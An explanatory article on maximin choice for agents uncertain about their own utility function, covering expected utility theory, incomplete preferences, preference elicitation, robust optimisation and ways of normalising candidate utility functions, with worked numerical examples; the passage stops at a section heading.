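# Maximin choice when an agent is uncertain about its own utility function

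## What does it mean to be uncertain about one's own utility function?

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number that measures how much an agent values it. Standard decision theory assumes that the agent knows its own utility function and is unsure only about what will happen. Maximin choice over utility functions is a rule for agents that lack this knowledge. Such an agent has a set of candidate utility functions and assigns no probabilities to them. It rates each action by the candidate under which that action does worst, then chooses the action with the highest rating. Economists use the rule to model cautious people. Some artificial intelligence researchers have considered it for machines whose designers cannot say exactly what the machine should pursue.

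### Lotteries, utility and policies

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. A coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails is a lottery, and so is a sure $50, which has only one outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an agent has utility 0 for winning nothing, 7 for $50 and 10 for $100. The coin flip has expected utility 5 and the sure $50 has 7, so the agent takes the sure money, even though both pay the same on average. An agent with utilities 0, 3 and 10 would flip the coin, since 5 is more than 3. Both agents choose the act with the highest expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives as the basic slogan of expected utility theory.

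Multiplying all the utilities by a positive factor, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the ranking of lotteries. Utilities of 20, 90 and 120 therefore represent the same preferences as 0, 7 and 10. The choice of scale doesn't matter with one utility function, but an agent that compares several candidate functions needs a common scale for them.

The case for expected utility rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. If an agent's ranking of lotteries satisfies four axioms, the agent must rank them by the expectation of some utility function. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), a paper on how to specify goals for learning machines, describes the theorem as the formal basis of the principle of maximum expected utility. Maximin agents violate one of the axioms, independence, which requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the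 same proportion never changes their ranking.

Many decisions unfold in steps. In these, the agent chooses a policy, which is a complete plan for what to do, possibly at random, after each observation. "Take the test, have the operation if it is positive, otherwise wait" is a policy. Once the probabilities of the observations and results are fixed, each policy leads to exactly one lottery over outcomes. The policy's expected utility is that of the lottery, so the same theory covers single choices and lifelong plans.

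A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. Utility functions can be averaged outcome by outcome, so 30% of one function plus 70% of another is again a utility function. All the weighted averages of two utility functions form their convex hull, which can be pictured as the line segment joining two points.

### Unknown odds and unknown values

An agent faces risk when it knows the probabilities, as with a fair coin. It faces Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, when it has no probabilities to work with. Some cases fall in between. So8res, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, describes a bettor who knows only that the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. One bet wins 60 cents on heads and loses 50 on tails, and a second bet reverses the sides. The bettor values each bet at the least favourable probability in the interval, which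 makes each worth minus 6 cents, so he declines both. He accepts the two together because the pair pays 10 cents whatever happens. Anyone with a single probability for heads would want at least one of the bets on its own; at 0.5, for example, each is worth 5 cents.

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the encyclopedia's article on rivals to expected utility theory, divides that theory into a utility function, a probability function and a norm for combining them. Maximin choice over utility functions concerns uncertainty about the first, which an agent can have even when it knows the probabilities. For example, a patient may have reliable statistics showing that a treatment offers a 70% chance of five more years, with constant fatigue, and still not know how bad five tired years are compared with two good ones. More medical data would make the 70% more precise but wouldn't settle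 that comparison. A bettor who knows he likes money but is unsure of the odds is instead uncertain about the probability function.

An agent can be uncertain about its own utility function in several ways. The simplest is being unsure how much outcomes are worth. *Maxmin under risk* (Maccheroni, 2002) interprets the maximin rule this way. A conservative person who can't settle the value of the outcomes acts as if they made many expected-utility evaluations and went by the lowest. *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space* (Cerreia-Vioglio, 2009) gives the example of an environmental policy for which the probabilities of the results are clear but their economic value is not.

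An agent can also be uncertain about its future tastes. Cerreia-Vioglio considers a person who picks a menu today and will consume something from it later, without knowing what he will like then. In an earlier model by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, such a person averages over his possible later tastes. Cerreia-Vioglio remarks that a cautious person might find the average too optimistic and look at the worst case instead. He also considers a person who is certain that more money is better but uncertain how much he dislikes risk. This person could be either the agent with utilities 0, 7, 10 or the one with utilities 0, 3, 10.

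Moral philosophers study this problem as moral uncertainty. In *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty*, the options may be policy measures or income distributions, and the agent is uncertain among finitely many valuations, each of which assigns a number to every option. The agent may know all the facts about an income distribution and still be unsure how much its inequality matters.

Finally, the designer of an artificial agent may not know what to tell it to pursue. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) study a machine that observes an expert's behaviour and tries to recover the expert's reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world. The behaviour is rarely enough to identify a single reward function. In their four-state example, at least three quite different reward functions explain why the expert keeps choosing the same action,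 because any one of three states might be the one worth reaching. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) studies a related design, in which the agent treats the rewards it receives as evidence about the true utility function.

These cases differ in whether the agent will ever resolve its uncertainty. A person eventually learns their future tastes, and a machine may be able to ask its designer, but a moral doubt may be permanent. The cases share a formal description, which consists of a set of candidate utility functions, called the utility set, and an agent that must choose before it knows which function is its own.

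### What happens if the agent does assign probabilities

The obvious response is to put a probability on each candidate utility function. Both machine-learning papers just described do this, as does the expected-value approach to moral uncertainty. An example with three options, x1, x2 and x3, and two candidate utility functions, v1 and v2, shows what follows. x1 might be a career that suits one set of tastes, x2 a career that suits the opposite set, and x3 a career that is tolerable either way.

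| Option | Utility under v1 | Utility under v2 | Lowest of the two | Average with probability 0.7 on v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| x2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| x3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fair coin between x1 and x2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Let q be the agent's probability that v1 is its utility function. Then x1 has expected utility 5q, x2 has 5(1 − q), and x3 has 3 whatever q is. The agent picks x1 when q is above 0.6, x2 when q is below 0.4, and x3 in between.

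Now look at an agent with q = 0.7 from the outside. It behaves exactly like an agent with no doubts at all whose utilities for the three options are 3.5, 1.5 and 3. This holds in general. If the candidates v<sub>i</sub> have probabilities q<sub>i</sub>, and a lottery p gives outcome x with probability p(x), then exchanging the order of the two sums gives

$$\sum_i q_i \sum_x p(x)\,v_i(x) \;=\; \sum_x p(x)\,\bar v(x), \qquad \text{where } \bar v(x)=\sum_i q_i\,v_i(x).$$

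The left side is the expected utility of the lottery, averaged over the candidates. The right side is the ordinary expected utility of the lottery under the single averaged function, where the uncertainty about values appears only in the weights used to form the average.

Ramachandran and Amir prove the corresponding result for policies that run over many steps. For a fixed policy, the total value is a weighted sum of the rewards of the states. The weights depend on how often and how soon the policy visits each state, but not on the rewards. The policy's average value across the possible reward functions therefore equals its value under the mean reward function, so the best policy under the whole distribution is the best policy for that mean. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends the proof from finite state spaces to continuous ones, provided that total rewards stay bounded. If the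 agent later observes evidence about which candidate reward function is true, its probabilities and the mean change, but it still has a single averaged function to maximise.

An agent with a prior over its possible utility functions is thus an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. It may have reason to gather information about its values, but it needs no new theory to choose given its current beliefs. Boutilier (2003) calls the left side of the equation "expected expected utility" and shows that maximising it has its own weakness, because the resulting decisions depend on how each candidate utility function is represented.

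A separate theory is needed when the agent declines to give the probabilities. In the example, the choice depends on whether q is above 0.6, and someone torn between two careers may have no grounds for saying 0.65 rather than 0.55. Any figure would settle the choice, but it would be invented. So8res gives the standard reply that at some point one has to act, and should then use the most accurate probability one can produce, however uncomfortable that is. He allows that an agent could be built to avoid unknown odds but regards the tendency in people as a bias. He is writing about odds on events, which forecasters can calibrate against long experience with coins and tennis matches. It is much less clear what would make a probability about one's own values accurate.

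### The maximin rule

Write V for the utility set, π for a policy, and X for the outcome to which the policy leads. The maximin rule tells the agent to choose a policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{v\in V}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[v(X)\big].$$

For each policy, the agent computes the expected utility under every candidate utility function and takes the lowest value. It then chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest. Maccheroni's rule ranks lotteries in the same way, so one lottery is at least as good as another when its lowest expected utility over the set of utility functions is at least as high.

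In the example, x1 and x2 each have a worst case of 0 and x3 has a worst case of 3, so a maximin agent picks x3. Randomising does not help. A mixture's worst case cannot exceed the average of its values under v1 and v2. That average is 2.5 for x1 and x2 and 3 for x3, so any mixture that puts weight on x1 or x2 has a worst case below 3. The result is the same whether V contains just v1 and v2 or their whole convex hull, because an option's value under a blend of the two lies between its values under v1 and v2, so the minimum always occurs at v1 or v2. The blends are the averaged functions from the previous calculation, one for each q, so maximin over the two candidates is equivalent to maximin over every probability that one might put on them.

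A maximin agent is not equivalent to an agent with a well-chosen prior, although an agent with q = 0.5 also picks x3. The difference appears when x3 is removed. With only x1 and x2 left, the maximin agent strictly prefers a fair coin flip between them, worth 2.5 in the worst case, to either option alone, worth 0. An agent with a prior always values the coin flip halfway between x1 and x2, so it never strictly prefers the flip to both. Cerreia-Vioglio explains the maximin agent's preference psychologically. A person unsure of his evaluations fears that whichever item he picks outright will turn out to be the poor one, and the coin at least leaves him a chance of the good one. Mixing options so that the value is not very low under any candidate utility function is called hedging.

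The better-known relative of this rule applies the minimum to beliefs. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), describe an agent with one utility function u and a closed convex set C of probability distributions over states of the world. An act f leads to a result that depends on the state, and the agent ranks acts by

$$\min_{P\in C}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[u(f)\big].$$

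Gilboa and Schmeidler motivate their maximin rule with an example from Daniel Ellsberg, which they set out in their 1986 working paper. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls, urn B holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion, and a correct bet on the colour of a ball pays $100. People tend to be indifferent between the colours in each urn, yet prefer betting on urn A. If they used a single probability to bet on urn B, red and black would both need a probability below one half, which is impossible. If instead the chance of black in urn B might be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and winning has utility 1 and losing 0, each bet on urn B has a minimum expected utility of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for each bet on urn A. Gilboa and Schmeidler also connect their rule to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1950 recommended minimax solutions for problems in which the experimenter has no prior distribution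 or does not know it.

*Single-crossing dominance* (2019) treats two rules as special cases of a single form: the Gilboa–Schmeidler rule, where the agent has one utility function and many beliefs, and "subjective cautious expected utility", where it has one belief and many utility functions. Under the second rule, the agent compares the valuations from its different utility functions in money rather than in units of utility.

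The mathematics is similar because expected utility is linear in both probabilities and utilities, but the two agents behave differently when the probabilities are known. If a fair coin is the only source of uncertainty, a Gilboa–Schmeidler agent maximises expected utility, since every distribution in C assigns the coin the same probabilities. An agent unsure of its own utility function still hedges, as in the coin flip between x1 and x2, where it knows all the probabilities and is unsure only of how much the outcomes are worth.

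## Where does the set of candidate utility functions come from?

The maximin rule takes the utility set as given, so adding or dropping a candidate can change what the agent chooses. An agent can build the set from comparisons it is already sure of, from its answers to questions, from the prices it would pay for gambles, or from variations on a best guess.

### Preferences with gaps

An agent that does not know its utility function may still be sure of some comparisons. The three careers from the previous section, x1, x2 and x3, have utilities 5, 0 and 3 under v1 and 0, 5 and 3 under v2. The agent's preferences are incomplete because it cannot rank every pair of options. For example, it cannot rank x1 against x3, because x1 is better under v1 and x3 under v2. But it can rank x3 above a fair coin flip between x1 and x2, because x3 is worth 3 and the flip is worth 2.5 under both functions.

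Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that incomplete preferences have this form whenever they satisfy the other standard axioms. Write p ≽ q if the agent finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q. Suppose that ≽ is transitive, that every lottery is at least as good as itself, and that independence holds. Suppose also that ≽ is continuous: if p<sub>n</sub> ≽ q<sub>n</sub> for every n, and the two sequences approach p and q, then p ≽ q. The outcomes may be a finite list or, more generally, a compact space such as all sums from $0 to $100. Then there is a closed convex set U of continuous utility functions such that

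$$p \succeq q \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \mathbb{E}_p[u]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_q[u]\ \text{ for every } u\in U.$$

Conversely, any such set produces preferences that satisfy the axioms. If the agent can rank every pair, one function is enough, and the result is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

Under independence, a comparison between p and q depends only on the difference p − q. The differences that the agent accepts form a convex cone, meaning that the sum of two of them, or a positive multiple of one, also points in an accepted direction. Continuity makes the cone closed. A closed convex cone is the overlap of all the half-spaces that contain it, and each half-space corresponds to a utility function whose expectation never falls in an accepted direction.

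Before the proof existed, von Neumann and Morgenstern had already doubted that a person can always decide between two alternatives. They suggested that utility might then have many dimensions but did not work the suggestion out. Manolo (2002) quotes their doubt in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, a manuscript of the same result written under a pen name. The manuscript also mentions a second reading of the set, in which the decision maker is a coalition and each member contributes a utility function.

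Incomplete preferences supply the candidate utility functions but not their relative scale, which can affect the maximin choice. Different sets can represent the same incomplete preferences, because multiplying a member by a positive number, adding a constant to it, or including weighted sums of members leaves the unanimous comparisons unchanged. Manolo proves that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when these operations, together with taking limits, generate the same larger set from both. However, these operations can change the maximin choice. For example, if v2 is multiplied by ten, it assigns 0, 50 and 30 to the three careers. The agent's unanimous comparisons stay the same, but its maximin choice moves from x3 to a lottery with probability 27/32 on x1 and 5/32 on x3, which is worth about 4.69 under both functions.

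Incomplete preferences don't determine what an agent should do when it has to choose between unranked options. Maximin is one rule for making that choice. In *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015) derive a closely related rule from incomplete preferences. Under their rule, the agent compares certainty equivalents, which are the certain amounts that have the same utility as a lottery under each utility function.

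If the agent is also unsure of its beliefs, the set has to represent uncertainty about both beliefs and utilities. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau drops completeness from a standard theory of choice under unknown probabilities and obtains a convex set of state-dependent expected utilities, in which the value of an outcome may vary with the state of the world. He needs a stronger axiom to reduce this to a set of pairs, each containing a probability distribution and a utility function that doesn't vary with the state.

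### Answers to comparison questions

Nobody can list every comparison that an agent is sure of, so in practice someone asks a limited number of questions. Suppose the outcomes are $0, $50 and $100. Set the utility of $0 at 0 and that of $100 at 10, and write t for the utility of $50. More money is better, so t lies between 0 and 10. The agent first chooses between a sure $50 and a 30% chance of $100. It takes the $50, so t is at least 3. It then chooses between a sure $50 and a 70% chance of $100 and takes the gamble, so t is at most 7. The utility set is now

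$$V=\{(0,\,t,\,10)\;:\;3\le t\le 7\}.$$

This set is a line segment whose endpoints are two utility functions from the previous section, the gambler's (0, 3, 10) and the cautious agent's (0, 7, 10).

In general, an agent that prefers p to q provides the inequality

$$\sum_x \big(p(x)-q(x)\big)\,u(x)\;\ge\;0.$$

The probabilities are known and the utilities are unknown, so each answer is a linear constraint that keeps the utility functions on one side of a flat surface. Once the scale is fixed, a finite number of these constraints leaves a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. For example, suppose a fourth outcome, $75, has utility s between t and 10. The two answers above leave a four-sided region in the plane of t and s. If the agent also prefers a sure $50 to a coin flip between $75 and nothing, then t ≥ s/2. This constraint removes one corner and leaves a five-sided region with corners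 (t, s) at (3, 3), (3, 6), (5, 10), (7, 10) and (7, 7).

Other kinds of information also give linear constraints. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin's *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty* combines a partial ranking of the options with partial information on how strong the preferences are. If the step from $0 to $50 matters to an agent at least as much as the step from $50 to $100, then t ≥ 10 − t, so t is at least 5.

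Operations researchers call the utility set an ambiguity set, and they call choosing the option with the best worst case over that set preference robust optimisation. An early version appears in *Decision Analysis with Incomplete Utility and Probability Information* (1993), where the decision maker states bounds on the certainty equivalent of a simple lottery and a series of strict preferences between payoffs. The recent literature takes its method from Armbruster and Delage (2015). Their paper, *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, combines answers about particular lotteries with general traits such as risk aversion, which means that each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. In the example, risk aversion alone puts t at 5 or above, and the two answers narrow this to between 5 and 7.

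Well-chosen questions shrink the set faster. In *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, Chen, Liu and Xu (2026) scale money to run from 0 to 1 and consider increasing, risk-averse utility functions with u(0) = 0, u(1) = 1 and a slope of at most L. For each sum y, they find the highest and lowest utility that the current set allows. They pick the y with the widest gap between the two and ask the agent to choose between y for sure and a lottery that pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, where p is the midpoint of the gap. Either answer halves the gap at y.

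In their example, L is 10. Before any question, the lowest possible utility curve is the straight line from 0 to 1, and the highest rises steeply to 1 at y = 0.1 and stays there. The gap is widest at 0.1, where utility could be anything from 0.1 to 1, so the decision maker is asked to choose between 0.1 for sure and a 55% chance of the top prize. Choosing the sure sum reduces the area between the highest and lowest curves from 0.45 to 0.225. A question at y = 0.7, which an older method drew at random, would have reduced it only to 0.375.

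Chen and colleagues prove that the set shrinks to the true function if the questions continue and every answer is correct. With L = 10, their formula guarantees that about 4,400 questions are enough to bring every candidate within 0.1 of the truth. Fewer may be enough, and in their numerical tests the set shrank much faster than with three older methods. They accept that nobody can ask one person very many questions, so a real questionnaire will usually end with a set of candidates rather than a single function.

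An agent's answer is a constraint on every candidate utility function only if all the candidates it considers possible agree with that answer. Suppose an agent already follows the maximin rule and therefore picks x3 over x1. A questioner who treats this choice as a constraint will delete v1, which ranks x1 above x3, although the agent still considers v1 possible. Treating answers as constraints suits an agent that answers only when it is sure, or an adviser whose client has one definite utility function that the adviser does not know, as Chen and colleagues assume.

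### Prices for gambles

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues explain how to learn about the set from a cautious agent's answers. They describe a person who faces an even chance of $0 or $10,000. She finds any certainty equivalent from $3,500 to $4,500 plausible, and when asked what she would pay, she says at most $3,500. An observer can then exclude every utility function that values the gamble at less than $3,500, because if her set contained one, she would have named a lower price.

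If the stated price for lottery p is c, each remaining function v must satisfy v<sup>−1</sup>(E<sub>p</sub>[v]) ≥ c. Since v is increasing, this is the same as

$$\mathbb{E}_p[v]\;\ge\;v(c),$$

which is again linear in v. Every further price excludes more functions. The observer's set always contains the agent's own set and shrinks towards it from above as the prices accumulate. Some extra functions survive forever, but these never give the lowest certainty equivalent for any lottery, so they don't affect the agent's choices. If the agent instead had a single definite utility function, the same price would give an equation, E<sub>p</sub>[v] = v(c), and would exclude the functions that value the gamble at more than $3,500 as well.

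### Formulas, trade-offs and best guesses

Even a long list of answers about money is consistent with infinitely many utility functions. Analysts can narrow the set by assuming a formula with one or two unknown numbers. If utility is x<sup>α</sup>, for instance, the range from $3,500 to $4,500 in the last example corresponds to values of α from about 0.66 to 0.87.

A single unknown number may be too few. As Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out, the power function with the smallest α gives the lowest certainty equivalent for every lottery, so their cautious agent would behave exactly like an expected-utility maximiser with that α. They suggest families with two unknown numbers, such as the Pareto utility function

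$$u(x)=1-\Big(1+\frac{x}{\gamma}\Big)^{-\kappa},\qquad \gamma>0,\ \kappa>0.$$

The usual measure of the utility function's risk aversion at wealth x is (κ + 1)/(x + γ). With κ = 3 and γ = 10 this is 4/(x + 10), and with κ = 1 and γ = 2 it is 2/(x + 2). Risk aversion is higher under the second function below x = 6 and under the first above it, so which function gives the worst case depends on the lottery.

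When outcomes have several attributes, the agent may be unsure how to trade them off. Someone comparing income distributions might value each at its average income minus k times its inequality, and be sure only that k lies between 0.2 and 0.5. Utility is linear in k, so the candidate utility functions form a line segment between the one with k = 0.2 and the one with k = 0.5. With more attributes, utility may be a weighted sum with unknown weights. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes how to narrow down these weights. The modeller starts with a region of possible weights, asks the decision maker to choose between two bundles of attributes, discards the weights that conflict with the choice, and uses the remaining weights to design the next question.

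An agent may also have a best guess that it does not fully trust. *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent* (2022) uses the set of all utility functions within a given radius of the guess, measured by the Kantorovich distance. For increasing functions with the same values at both ends, this distance is the area between their graphs. Suppose money runs from 0 to 1 and the guess is the straight line u(x) = x. A radius of 0.1 then admits every power function x<sup>α</sup> with α from 2/3 to 3/2, along with many less regular curves. Once the agent has a guess, the method does not require asking it questions about its preferences. The weakness is that the radius determines how cautious the agent will be, and it cannot be derived from the guess.

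### Why only the convex hull matters

Some of these sets are not convex. For example, the average of two different power functions is not a power function, and a person torn between two moral views might reject every compromise between them. This makes no difference under the maximin rule, because the lowest expected utility over any set equals the lowest over its convex hull, as with the two candidates in the career example.

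To prove this, fix a policy π and take any function in the hull, v̄ = Σ<sub>i</sub> λ<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>, where the v<sub>i</sub> belong to V and the weights λ<sub>i</sub> are non-negative and sum to 1. Expected utility is linear in the utility function, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\bar v]\;=\;\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[v_i]\;\ge\;\min_i\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[v_i]\;\ge\;\inf_{v\in V}\mathbb{E}_\pi[v].$$

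Therefore, no average can give a policy a lower value than the worst member of V does. The hull also contains V, so its lowest value for the policy cannot be higher than V's, and the two are equal. This holds for every policy, so the agent ranks policies the same way with either set.

For a polytope, the agent therefore only has to check the corners. In the four-outcome example, five functions can replace the infinitely many inside the region. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove the same result for the lowest certainty equivalent. Their proof has an extra step because certainty equivalents are not linear in v. If c is the lowest certainty equivalent in the set, every function v in the set satisfies E<sub>p</sub>[v] ≥ v(c). Averaging these inequalities shows that every blend satisfies the same inequality, so no blend has a certainty equivalent below c.

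### Wrong and inconsistent answers

Most of these methods assume that the answers are correct. In the example from Chen and colleagues, the true utility at y = 0.1 is about 0.61. If the decision maker took the 55% gamble by mistake, the modeller would keep only functions with a utility of at most 0.55 at that point. This would exclude the true utility function, and later correct answers could not restore it because each answer can only remove functions.

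Answers can also contradict each other. *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2021) assumes that at least one utility function fits all of the decision maker's answers, but acknowledges that cognitive biases and errors in questioning may make this false. Suppose an agent prefers $50 to a 60% chance of $100, and later prefers a 50% chance of $100 to $50. On the scale used above, t must be at least 6 and at most 5, so the utility set is empty.

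*Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) tests two repairs. One loosens each inequality and caps the total amount of loosening. If the cap is 1 in the example, the constraints become t ≥ 6 − γ<sub>1</sub> and t ≤ 5 + γ<sub>2</sub> with γ<sub>1</sub> + γ<sub>2</sub> ≤ 1, so the set contains every t from 5 to 6. The paper reports that its method of computing the worst case works very well with errors of this kind.

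The other repair caps the number of wrong answers. If at most one of the two answers is wrong, t is either at least 6 or at most 5. This set has a gap between 5 and 6, but its convex hull runs from 0 to 10. By the result just proved, a maximin agent with this set behaves as though it had answered no questions. Further answers would help, because still only one of them could be wrong.

### When the true function is outside the set

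Some agents have preferences that are incomplete and will remain so. They have no true utility function that the set could omit, and the set fully describes what they value. If an agent does have a true utility function u*, and u* is in the set or its convex hull, then the true expected utility of the policy it chooses by maximin is at least that policy's worst-case value over the set.

The guarantee weakens gradually as u* moves away. Suppose some function v in the set differs from u* by at most ε on every outcome. Then the chosen policy π satisfies

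$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[u^*]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[v]-\varepsilon\;\ge\;m-\varepsilon.$$

A small error in the set therefore does little harm, but a large one can make the guarantee worthless. In the career example, the agent picks x3 and counts on a utility of at least 3. If its true utilities for x1, x2 and x3 are 4, 4 and 0, it gets 0 when it could have had 4. The closest function in the hull assigns the options 2.5, 2.5 and 3. That function is wrong by 3 about x3, so the agent's shortfall of 3 from the guarantee is the largest the inequality allows.

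The set can exclude the agent's true utility function even when every answer is honest, if the questioner assumes the wrong theory of how the agent chooses. In *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026) simulate a decision maker who follows cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities as well as valuing outcomes. They then build the utility set as though the decision maker maximised expected utility. From 40 questions onwards, the true value function lies outside the set.

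This can happen after a single question. Under a distortion function that Zhang and colleagues use for illustration, a 70% chance counts as about 62%. Someone whose true t is 6.5 then values a 70% chance of $100 at 6.2 and takes the sure $50. The questioner concludes that t is at least 7. The set of candidate values isn't empty, so no contradiction reveals the mistake.

A larger set is more likely to contain the true utility function, but it makes the agent more cautious. In the three-outcome example, if t may be anything from 0 to 10, the agent rates a sure $50 no higher than nothing and would give it up for a 1% chance of $100. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) treats excessive caution as a primary concern with preference robust optimisation and looks for ways to reduce it.

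## How can candidate utility functions be put on a common scale?

A maximin agent needs a common scale because it compares utilities from different functions to find the lowest, and rescaling one function can change which is lowest. An agent with only one utility function can use any scale.

In the career example, v1 assigns 5, 0 and 3 to x1, x2 and x3, v2 assigns 0, 5 and 3, and the agent picks x3. Multiplying v2 by ten moves the agent to a mixture of x1 and x3. If it takes x1 with probability a and x3 otherwise, its expected utility is 3 + 2a under v1 and 30(1 − a) under the rescaled v2. The first rises with a and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at a = 27/32. Subtracting 2 from the original v2 instead gives −2, 3 and 1. If the agent takes x2 with probability b and x3 otherwise, its expected utility is 3(1 − b) under v1 and 1 + 2b under the shifted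 v2, and these are equal at b = 2/5. In both cases, no other mixture gives a higher minimum expected utility.

| Version of v2 | Maximin policy | Value under v1 | Value under v2 on its original scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | x3 for certain | 3 | 3 |
| Multiplied by 10 | x1 with probability 27/32, otherwise x3 | 4.69 | 0.47 |
| Lowered by 2 | x2 with probability 40%, otherwise x3 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

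The preferences behind v2 are the same in all three rows. Inflating v2 removes most of its protection, because a small chance of x3 is enough to keep the inflated number high. Lowering v2 gives it more protection, because the agent has to raise the lowered number. Small changes also matter, since multiplying v2 by 1.1 gives x1 a probability of about 6%, and lowering it by 5 or more makes the agent choose x2 for certain.

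Inflating a utility function reduces its protection here only because the utilities are positive. If the agent first subtracts 5 from both functions, it still picks x3, which is now worth −2 under each. Multiplying v2 by ten then lowers x3's value under v2 to −20, so the agent shifts towards v2, taking x2 with probability 18/23 and x3 otherwise.

An agent that assigns probabilities to its candidates and compares average utilities needs a common unit but no common zero, because adding a constant to v2 raises every option's average by the same amount. A maximin agent needs both. Suppose the first agent gives v1 a probability of 0.7. Multiplying v2 by ten changes the averages for x1, x2 and x3 to 3.5, 15 and 11.1, so the agent switches from x1 to x2. The larger scale gives v2 more influence over this agent but less over the maximin agent.

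The scale also determines which functions count as averages of the candidates, so an equal compromise between v1 and v2 is undefined until the agent chooses a scale. The function halfway between v1 and v2 assigns 2.5, 2.5 and 3 to x1, x2 and x3, so x3 is best. The function halfway between v1 and the inflated v2 assigns them 2.5, 25 and 16.5, so x2 is best.

### Setting the status quo to zero

Status quo normalisation shifts each candidate utility function so that doing nothing has expected utility zero. Suppose the agent's present job has utility 1 under v1 and 2 under v2. After the shift, x1 is worth 4 under v1 and −2 under v2, x2 is worth −1 and 3, and x3 is worth 2 and 1. The maximin agent takes x3 with probability 80% and x2 with probability 20%. Subtracting 2 from v2 beforehand would not change the shifted numbers, because the present job's utility under v2 would also fall by 2.

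This fixes the zero point but not the units. Multiplying v2 by ten still changes the policy, to 75% x3 and 25% x1. Whatever the units, the agent never chooses a policy that is worse than doing nothing under any candidate, because doing nothing guarantees zero. The method assumes that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning and that the agent can predict its consequences well enough to value them under every candidate. Minimax regret, which uses shortfalls from the best available option, also removes the zero point but still needs a common unit.

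### Giving every candidate the same range

An agent can fix both the zero and the unit by setting each candidate's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. In the career example, v1 becomes 1, 0 and 0.6, and v2 becomes 0, 1 and 0.6. The agent then picks x3, even if v2 had been rescaled or shifted beforehand.

Gajdos and Kandil derive this scale from axioms in *The Ignorant Observer* (2006). They consider an observer who ranks social policies without knowing which member of society she will be, which is formally like not knowing which utility function is one's own. They represent her ignorance by the set of all probability distributions over identities. Under the strongest version of their axioms, she ranks a policy y by

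$$\theta\,\min_i \hat V_i(y)\;+\;(1-\theta)\,\frac1n\sum_i \hat V_i(y), \qquad \hat V_i(y)=\frac{V_i(y)-\min V_i}{\max V_i-\min V_i}.$$

Here V<sub>i</sub> is person i's utility function, n is the number of people, and the observer's preferences determine θ, a number between 0 and 1. Setting θ = 1 gives pure maximin, which the philosopher John Rawls defended as a principle of justice, and θ = 0 gives the plain average that the economist John Harsanyi defended. Gajdos and Kandil prefer a value in between. Anyone who thinks some people have more at stake than others must reject the equal ranges, and therefore at least one of the axioms.

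A range depends on which outcomes the agent includes. Suppose there is a fourth career worth 0 under v1 and −20 under v2. Nobody would choose it, but including it stretches the range of v2 from 5 to 25, so x1, x2 and x3 now score 0.8, 1 and 0.92 under v2. Instead of choosing x3 for certain, the maximin agent now takes x1 with probability 8/13. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on joint research with the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, gives a related result for agents that normalise their candidates and then add them up. Any such method is sensitive to irrelevant options if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't simply follow one candidate.

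The agent also has to scale the candidates before it blends them. Adding blends to the set leaves a maximin agent's ranking unchanged only if the blends keep the scale they inherit from the candidates. For example, the equal blend of v1 and v2 assigns 2.5, 2.5 and 3. Rescaling this blend to run from 0 to 1 changes those values to 0, 0 and 1. A coin flip between x1 and x2 is worth 0.5 under each scaled candidate but 0 under the rescaled blend.

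Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord raise another objection in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Sophie gives 1% credence to a moral theory that forbids all lies and 99% to a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. Giving the two theories equal ranges makes the lie as bad under the first as forcing ten billion people into agony is under the second. If Sophie maximises expected value, she must not lie, and this would hold even at 0.000001% credence in the first theory.

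A maximin Sophie ignores her credences, but her choice is odd in a different way, because she tosses a coin over whether to lie to save her family. Under the theory that forbids lying, honesty scores 1 and the lie 0. Suppose that under utilitarianism both options score close to 0.5, with the lie slightly higher, because one family makes little difference on that scale. If Sophie is certain to be honest, her worst case is the utilitarian score, just under 0.5. Raising the probability that she lies raises that score slightly and lowers her score under the other theory. Her worst case is best when the two scores are equal, which happens when she lies with a probability of about one half.

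### Giving every candidate the same variance

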